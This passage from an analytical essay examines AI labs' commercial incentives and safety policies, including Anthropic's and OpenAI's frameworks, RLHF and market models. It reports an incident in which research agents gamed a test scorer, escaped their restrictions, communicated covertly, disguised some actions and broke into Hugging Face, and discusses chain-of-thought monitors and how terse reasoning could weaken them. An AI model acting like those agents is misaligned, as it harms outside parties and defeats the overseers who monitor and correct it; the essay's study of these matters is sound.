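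There is better outside evidence about the faulty test than about the training. OpenAI asked the investigators to add the question of whether the test contributed, and a faulty test is also the less embarrassing explanation for the company. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigators' remit, and the evidence about it is OpenAI's own admission, which nobody outside the company has checked.

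Commercial pressure could have influenced the training, since customers value persistence and teamwork and OpenAI sells agents that work together. But a university group using the same scorers would probably have taught its agents the same habits. The internal model wasn't for sale, and OpenAI ran the test to decide what protections its products needed. Nothing public suggests that it left the protections off to save money or meet a launch date. Habits from training, combined with a faulty test and missing safeguards, explain the incident better than a direct pursuit of revenue does.

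### Why readable reasoning may cost more

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Another AI system can read this reasoning and alert staff when an agent plans something dangerous. OpenAI had such monitors but had not applied them to the ExploitGym tests. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

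But text costs money to produce, because a model generates its reasoning one token at a time and each token uses computing power. If an agent could reason equally well in shorthand half as long, its reasoning would cost about half as much and finish sooner. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final result doesn't reward the model for writing full sentences. If the lab also penalizes length, training may reward shorthand, even if nobody set out to make the reasoning harder to read.

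Some of the reasoning from July was already terse. One agent, considering whether the attack was within its task, wrote "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." A person can still follow that, but Wijk and colleagues found many passages difficult to interpret without a lot of context. A lab might save more by letting a model reason in internal numbers that it never turns into words, but then a monitor would have no text to read.

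The agents' written reasoning was in one respect more trustworthy than the record of their actions, because they made little effort to disguise it. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had deliberately disguised, all in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so this doesn't show that their reasoning would have been as open if they had been trying to deceive people.

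When OpenAI trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and gives it access to tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, the rule covers all use with tools. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep reasoning readable, because a model whose reasoning the monitors couldn't follow would be harder to use under OpenAI's own rules, even if it were cheaper to run. The rule works only if OpenAI keeps it and someone notices when the reasoning gradually becomes less clear.

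### Selling to themselves

A lab can also use agents on its own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An agent that did the researchers' work could reduce that cost, but the larger benefit is getting a better model before a rival does. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the next model. A plan to build AI that improves AI, like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, therefore makes commercial sense even if nobody outside the company buys the research agent.

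The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect on how much AI already contributes looks impressive at first:

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | Up about 8 times from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Productivity gain in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Any check beyond staff's own estimates |
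| Productivity gain in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Any check beyond workers' own estimates |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to AI coding | Up 100 times in six months | What the coding achieved |

These figures don't measure scientific progress. An engineer who produces eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and a share that has grown a hundredfold can still be small if it started near zero. In the labs' own tests, models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

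The investors who cover the labs' losses also care about these numbers. If a lab persuades them that its research is about to accelerate, it can raise money before that happens, so outsiders have reason to want independent measurements.

### Will the research speed itself up?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it need not, because even if AI does all the research, ideas may become harder to find more quickly than the machines become better at finding them.

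They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if labs stopped adding staff and chips. For it to do so, improvements in AI would have to raise research productivity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements. Their condition comes to:

return to research × research gain per capability point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is how quickly algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. An algorithm improves when a lab needs less computing power to train an equally capable model. They put the return at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The index rises 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The condition then requires each extra point to raise research productivity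 by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents arrived is 9%.

Suppose algorithms become 10% more efficient. At a return of 1, labs then need 10% more research effort to keep improving them at the same pace. The efficiency gain adds about 0.6 points to the index, and each point raises research productivity by 9%, so productivity rises by roughly 5.5%. The rest of the extra effort has to come from more staff and chips. Without them, progress continues but slows down.

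The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the required gain. They call the calculation very rough and say the 9% figure appears to be rising. Both I. J. Good's "unquestionably" and a confident claim that acceleration won't happen therefore seem too strong.

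Even a real acceleration of AI research could stop early. By one estimate in the paper, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. AI systems that produced research ideas twice as fast would still have to wait for chips to test them. Some parts of the process also have a natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as efficient. Once AI has improved the parts of research it is good at, further progress depends on the remaining parts.

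Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check. A program can measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but it can't easily measure whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. Automation could therefore speed up work on capability more than work on safety, even in a lab that valued both equally. Cunningham and colleagues don't model safety research, so this conclusion is an extension of their argument.

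They do consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes far better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, without becoming much better at the varied work that most of the economy needs. A lab could then spend heavily on automated research and earn less from it than investors had hoped.

### Harm shown and harm feared

The commercial case for agents is strong, but the four-part test depends on whether expected revenue drove the choice to build them. Chan and colleagues also name military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige as reasons to build agents, and competition for talent gives labs a reason to pursue impressive research. No public record shows a frontier lab choosing agents over a safer product because agents would earn more. Revenue seems very likely to have influenced how much labs invest in agents, but it is less certain that labs would have ignored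 agents without it. The motive for automating research is even harder to isolate, because a lab that wanted only scientific progress would also want faster research.

OpenAI could have run the July test more safely. It later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI needn't always test models this way, because a test with every protection on can't show what a model might do without them. It could have kept the protections off and the monitors on. For agents in general, supervision and narrow permissions are realistic options, whereas a Scientist AI would have required a different research programme years earlier.

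Hugging Face had no part in the test, but someone else's software broke into its systems, took private data and left the company to clean up. Economists would call this harm an externality, though it came from an internal experiment and not from a product that customers were using. There is no comparable evidence yet that automating AI research has harmed anyone.

Bengio and colleagues fear something much worse, an irreversible loss of human control that could end in extinction. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is, but argue that such an extreme outcome calls for caution. The July incident makes parts of their account more plausible, because agents escaped their restrictions, cooperated and tried to hide what they had done. But the agents were pursuing a better test score, and the incident doesn't show that they had any lasting aim of gaining power over people. Automated research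 adds to the concern because it leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous system.

Warnings about agents had been public for years, and OpenAI had specific evidence before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff began closing some of the routes the agents had used. The staff did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI soon resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

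OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. It says the people leading the July response hadn't understood what the earlier observations meant. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed but no reliable way to get it to the people who could stop the tests, and it didn't knowingly put Hugging Face's security at risk.

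## The reasons labs give, and how well they hold

The people who run frontier labs often warn that AI could be disastrous, and they have given public reasons for building it anyway. Most of these reasons are versions of six arguments, all of which suit a company that needs revenue. The arguments could still be sound, but a lab may accept a convenient argument too easily, so it is worth asking what each one assumes, how well those assumptions match events, and what evidence would count against it.

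### Revenue pays for safety research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that careful developers who paused while others carried on "would lose their ability to do safety research". They would also lose income, and Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says that commercial success makes the company's research on frontier models possible.

This argument works only if safety research costs more than donors and governments would pay, and the lab spends a good part of its extra income on it. The research also has to reduce danger more than the products that fund it increase it.

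Some safety research is expensive. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported an extensive laboratory trial because its quick tests could no longer show how much biological risk its models posed. It also built classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's replies to block help with weapons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ran an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so investors pay for much of this work, but they invest because they expect revenue.

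There is much less evidence about how labs divide the money. Staff said OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of compute the company had promised it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, but doesn't give an amount.

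A lab can also spend more on safety while giving it a smaller share of its budget. Suppose a lab spends $20 million on safety research and $80 million on making its models more capable. If its budget grows tenfold and safety's share falls from 20% to 5%, safety research gets $50 million, two and a half times as much as before, while capability research gets $950 million, almost twelve times as much. The lab can truthfully say that growth paid for more safety research. But if more capable models need proportionally more safety research, the increase may not make anyone safer.

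The argument that revenue funds safety research is strongest when the alternative is no income. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and found that it couldn't afford to build large models on donations. It would count against the argument if safety's share of spending had fallen through several years of fast growth, or if a lab had cut safety research first when money ran short. Labs could settle the matter by publishing that share each year.

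### A careful lab has to stay at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company exists largely because "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. If large models turn out to be dangerous, experiments on them may be the only way to convince anyone. Anthropic admits that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and calls the choice a balancing act.

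These reasons support having access to powerful models, but they are weaker reasons for selling them and weaker still for being first. A lab in second place can study models that are nearly as powerful. Anthropic seems to have accepted something like this at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only once publicly available models had come closer to its capabilities. Anthropic is now one of the world's largest sellers of AI.

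Some safety research doesn't need a frontier model. Anthropic planned to study deception by training it into models too small to be dangerous. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot with only eight billion parameters could learn to target vulnerable users. But Anthropic's study of reward hacking used tasks from the company's production training, which few outsiders could have obtained.

A lab at the frontier may also influence its rivals, and this is the argument for which Anthropic has the best evidence. In September 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed, and note that California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for their laws. The evaluation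 group METR was promoting the same idea at the time, so some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic.

In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses anyone's incentives. He argues that its founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist that incentive needs a long justification. Anthropic has since given its trustees the power to choose most of its directors. This partly answers his objection, but the financial incentive has also grown enormously.

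If researchers kept finding the same problems in small or old models as in new ones, a careful lab would have less reason to be at the frontier. The argument would also look weaker if rivals stopped copying Anthropic's safeguards, or if Anthropic regularly released dangerous capabilities before anyone else had them, since it would then be setting the pace it says it has to match.

### Gradual release lets everyone learn

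OpenAI treats early and frequent releases as a form of caution. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than people. A series of small releases gives governments time to write rules and users time to form habits, and it lets the developer find faults that its own tests missed. OpenAI repeats the point in *How we think about safety and alignment*, adding that theory and laboratory experiments are not enough.

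Releasing AI in stages works if each step is small enough that people can recover from its mistakes and learn from them before the next one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 illustrates the strengths and limits of this approach. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, but the version it restored also flattered people.

Learning from a model may also take longer than the gap between releases. Anthropic says its biological trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Users also can't learn anything from an unreleased model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

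How a lab interprets its own history also matters. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now regards that decision as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees, arguing that the company released GPT-2 in stages, exactly as it now recommends. The absence of a disaster can't show whether the caution was excessive, because we would see the same outcome if it had prevented harm or been unnecessary.

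Scott Alexander raised a different objection in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagines ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise would not require the company to do anything today. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but didn't specify how it would recognise that point.

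Keeping models secret could easily be worse than releasing them gradually. A lab that did so for five years would still have the models, but outsiders would know nothing about their faults. Cheng and colleagues could measure flattery in 11 chatbots because companies had released them. The argument for gradual release would fail if a release caused irreversible harm, or if labs kept repeating faults that earlier releases had exposed. The delay in Anthropic's biological trials already counts against the argument, at least for dangers that take a year to study.

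### A less careful rival would do it anyway

Anthropic argues in its policy that if one lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument assumes that a rival would build much the same system at about the same time, with no more care, and would not slow down in response to the lab's example. The race models show that leaving is pointless only if the danger would stay about the same without the lab.

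The argument that rivals will take the next step anyway is least plausible for the lab in front. If it is nine months ahead, nobody else can take that step for nine months, so it could wait and gain most of that time for research or regulation. A lab in fourth place has a better excuse. But every lab can make this argument at once, and all of them may be describing their rivals accurately while together creating the situation they complain about.

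Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its policy, gives the best defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a pause by one careful lab might gain a few months and then leave fewer careful people at the frontier. He doesn't want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looks possible, but he objects to promising in advance that it will pause regardless of what other labs do.

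### How safety policies came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the company had to have specified safeguards in place. It described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

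The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace from the original policy. That policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also then press the US government to act.

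OpenAI added a competitor clause of its own six months later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. At the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical threshold, it needs them during development, and must halt further work until it has specified what they are. But if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

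- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announce the change publicly, and
- keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The last condition keeps two labs with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the clause still lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

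The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI's weaker safeguards then raised it to 3.1%, that would add one attack every thousand years on average, but the change might seem too small to matter. Several labs could each decide the same about their own contribution.

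In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures, such as protecting models from theft by hostile governments, are mostly recommendations to the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

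An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
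| Anthropic has no clear lead and a rival lacks strong safety measures | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

In the first situation, Anthropic accepts that a clear lead gives it room to wait, which answers the objection about the leading lab. The third situation worries people most, and there the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but found a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not prove the risk was either low or high. It had hoped that governments would act as the evidence grew, but US politics had turned toward competitiveness. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

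Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company might have had to stop work for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He also found that staff worked faster when a target was hard but achievable. When it was impossible, they tried approaches that were unlikely to succeed or carried on as usual.

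Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it was better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that a risk report admitting to serious danger will attract far less attention than a pause would have, and that other labs will copy the weaker pledge without the extra disclosure. They argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a forecast that a careful lab would fall behind reckless ones, a situation that it acknowledges in the policy "has not yet arisen".

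Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. That forecast was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company paused again in September to concentrate on safety, and says this hurt its competitive position.

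These pauses show that a leading lab can stop important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could sustain a year-long pause. An embarrassing attack probably did as much to cause them as the written policy did. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, as it had said it would before any model reached the Critical threshold. So both companies revised their strictest rules as their models approached the point where those rules would apply. Evidence that rivals slow down when a leader does, or that they were much further behind than it believed, would weaken the argument that they would do the work anyway.

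### Adults should choose for themselves

OpenAI wants society to set very wide limits on the use of AI and individual users to have "a lot of discretion" within them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company's October 2026 rules for model behaviour also tell its models to help people make their own decisions. Altman used the same principle to defend erotica in ChatGPT.

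Few people would want a lab to decide which lawful conversations are good for its customers. The lab would have a great deal of power over them, and it would often be wrong. Someone who finds comfort in a companion chatbot at three in the morning may know better than its critics what else is available to her then.

The argument from user choice depends on the user being an adult who understands the product and bears the consequences. It doesn't justify offering AI companions to children, which New Mexico accused Meta of allowing. Nor does it justify Grok's undressing tool, because the women in the photographs had not agreed to its use.

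A user's choice is harder to judge when the product influences it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise, and in the study of chatbot replies to goodbyes, people stayed longest when the reply made them curious. In a sense they chose to stay, but the developer of such a chatbot would have chosen that reply because it makes people stay.

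OpenAI's formal safety process offers little protection here. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That scope makes sense for a framework about catastrophes, but it would leave out a chatbot that slightly worsened the judgment of a hundred million people.

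Researchers could test the argument that people use a feature because they want it by telling users how the feature works and asking whether they still want it. If most people switched off a chatbot's flattery or its pleas not to leave once they understood how these worked, their earlier use would be poor evidence of what they wanted. If informed users kept these features on and were still glad of it a year later, critics would have to explain why anyone else should decide for them.

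### Safety work and capability work are the same work

OpenAI says that discussing safety and capability separately is "a false dichotomy" because its best safety work has come from its most capable models. Anthropic divides its research into work that makes models better at tasks in general, work that makes them more helpful and honest, and work that looks for hidden flaws. Safety and commercial goals overlap most in the second group, where the same technique can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

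Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs to that group. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others developed an early version in 2017, while Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI and Leike was at DeepMind. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 answers. The method appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour, although nobody knows how to write a formula for it, or even for a good backflip.

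Five years later OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way and became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Critics concluded that safety researchers had given the industry the technique it needed to turn language models into a business.

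Christiano defended this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed a basic method to build on before they could tackle the harder problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. He thought the commercial boost was small, because companies could have achieved nearly as much by training models to imitate good examples, and would soon have developed RLHF themselves. He also thought that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated what the models could do and been more shocked by later progress. But he warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in safety.

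Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled that anyone could call the boost small just after ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational product that was easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had already improved. He argued that imitating good conversations would have had much the same effect.

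The evidence falls between the two views. In OpenAI's study of GPT-3, imitation alone produced a good part of the improvement, and human feedback added more. Nobody can say how many months it saved. Two of Christiano's points, that someone else would have done it anyway and that gradual change is safer than sudden change, are versions of other arguments in this debate and share their weaknesses.

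It is also unclear how much safety the method delivers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people can't reliably judge answers to hard questions and that a model can learn to mislead them. GPT-4o's flattery is a mild example. Anthropic maintains that work on the technique was safety research, because the company's later methods, including Constitutional AI, would have been impossible without it. That is probably true, but it doesn't refute the critics' complaint that the same technique helped sales.

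OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, which is a good test of its own position. Applying the test requires measuring safety separately from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked whether the models that ranked high on it also ranked high on safety tests.

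Scores on safety tests often rose with a model's general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 on a popular test of truthfulness and on one of moral knowledge, so a lab could expect a better score from almost any larger model. The correlation was much weaker on tests of whether models resist users who try to get round the safeguards. On tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

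A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that makes fewer factual errors is safer for a patient who asks about her medication, however the lab achieved it. But that improvement would have come with the next model anyway, so it is little evidence of what the safety researchers contributed. If a lab improved only on tests that follow capability, while resistance to misuse or deception stayed the same, that would count against the claim that safety work and capability work are the same. The argument is strongest for techniques like human feedback and weakest for the search for hidden flaws, which may produce nothing the lab can sell and may give it a reason to delay a release.

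### How a sincere argument can mislead

The people who make these arguments may fully believe them. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to their schedule.

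Engineers first found damage to a seal after a flight in 1981. They analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable, and the next flights came back safely. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold might stop the seals from working. By then they were arguing against years of official findings that damaged seals were safe enough. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Schedules and budgets had influenced what everyone considered reasonable, so nobody had to choose money over safety.

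AI labs have also made small departures from safe practice. OpenAI reportedly cut the time for safety tests, and in July 2026 it resumed its agent tests despite earlier signs that agents were breaking the rules.

Anthropic lists the changes to its policy in a public log. In October 2024 it allowed six months between full assessments of a model instead of three, because frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its next level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level the same month. It said the main danger came from large numbers of users, not from employees stealing the model. Nine months later, it dropped its pledge to pause.

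Each of these changes had a sensible explanation, and the log also contains stricter rules, such as a 2026 amendment that lets Anthropic's trustees request an outside review. Karnofsky objects to treating every revision as a betrayal, arguing that a lab that can't correct a bad rule will follow it badly or ignore it. But a lab that is getting used to danger may give the same explanation as one that is correcting a bad rule. It helps to check whether new evidence or a deadline came before the change.

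An argument can also mislead when people use it only to support going ahead. Labs cite the value of gradual release when they launch a model, but the same argument would sometimes require them to wait until researchers had finished studying the last one. They mention fast rivals to explain why they can't stop, and have less reason to mention slow ones. The pressure Karnofsky described also favored going ahead, because only a finding of danger could have stopped the company. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic pause. It could instead have kept the pause and let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

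Finally, most of these arguments come without a stopping condition, an observation that the lab has agreed in advance would make it stop. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, its job would be to sound the alarm and help prevent the development of dangerous AI. It warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, but didn't name any. OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closer, since it is defined by specific abilities and requires a halt. But OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold and what safeguards would end the halt.

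RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI has since said it would rather give up superintelligent AI than risk losing control of humanity's future. OpenAI proposes that labs prove they have adequate safeguards before each new level of capability, starting with the ability to monitor what their systems do. That could become a real condition for stopping if OpenAI published the test, and the score that counts as failing, before training the model.

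## When profit favours safety, and what can change the incentive

Markets reward some kinds of safety. Anthropic, for example, depends heavily on a few large customers. If Claude deleted one of those companies' databases, the company could move its work to OpenAI without waiting for a court or a regulator. Large customers can also test a model before they buy it and write penalties for failure into the contract. Their preferences affect other products too. OpenAI gave up its plan for erotica while it was pursuing business contracts that it could have lost over a scandal.

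Lawsuits also cost money, and Character.AI cited legal difficulties among its reasons for filing for bankruptcy.

Reputation protects customers less when a company can hide a fault. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max before the plane's first fatal crash in 2018. Even airlines, which are expert buyers with a great deal to lose, didn't find out in time.

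These pressures work best when the harm is quick, easy to trace and falls on the customer:

| Harm | Who suffers | When anyone notices | What the developer stands to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | At once | The contract |
| A chatbot tells a user she was right to cut off her sister | The user and her sister | Perhaps never | Very little |
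| An image tool undresses a stranger | The stranger | Within hours | Reputation, and damages if the stranger sues |
| An agent breaks into another company | That company | Days or weeks later | Reputation, and damages if the company sues |
| A lab loses control of a very capable system | Everyone | Possibly too late | Everything |

In the second case, the market may even reward the harm, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering chatbot.

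### Who pays for a safer model

Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a lab and build their own product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who pays for safety in that arrangement. For example, a group of travel agencies may use the same lab's model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

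The lab first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the lab, adds training of its own and competes for customers. The lab's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training fits its business better but helps nobody else. An agency's cost per sale, including the cost of accidents, is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the lab uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's data carries over to the agency's work, and β measures how quickly more data prevents accidents. Training can reduce the part of the cost that depends on b, but it can't reduce a.

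Competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can win customers from the others. This raises its own profit, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch agencies. With five agencies, a service similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise joint profits.

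Joint profit leaves out customers' interests, so this result doesn't mean the chatbots are too safe. If we also count what customers gain from the agencies' services, the agencies train only about 9% more than the best amount, and this measure still ignores any harm that accidents do to customers directly.

More competitors don't necessarily make the products safer, either. With five agencies instead of two, each sells less and so has less to gain from a safer chatbot. If the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total safety training behind each chatbot falls by about 20%.

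The lab has a different problem. Suppose extra training would cost it $30 million and save each of the five agencies $10 million. The work is worth doing, since it would save $50 million in total. But the lab must pay for it before negotiating the fees, and with half the bargaining power it would recover only $25 million, so it doesn't do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the missing $5 million, but each negotiates only its own fee.

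With the same five agencies and a ρ of 0.5, a lab that charges a flat subscription collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token, as labs usually do with business customers, it collects about an eighth. A per-token fee raises an agency's cost on every sale and drives away some of its customers, so each dollar of fees costs the agency more than the lab receives.

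In these cases the agencies make up the difference with their own training. The chatbots are no less safe, but five agencies each pay for work that the lab could have done once. The chatbots are less safe when the lab should have done more training than the agencies would do themselves. Tsoy suggests a subsidy for the lab's safety work, which the government could partly fund by taxing the companies that benefit.

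The model excludes catastrophes and treats safety as something that saves an agency money. If customers enjoy a chatbot's flattery, it costs the agency nothing. Then b is zero, and neither the agencies nor the lab spends anything on reducing the flattery.

### Labs that gave up speed or revenue

In 2026 both leading labs gave up some speed, and OpenAI also delayed a product. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it had secured those systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted on 28 August.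 Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

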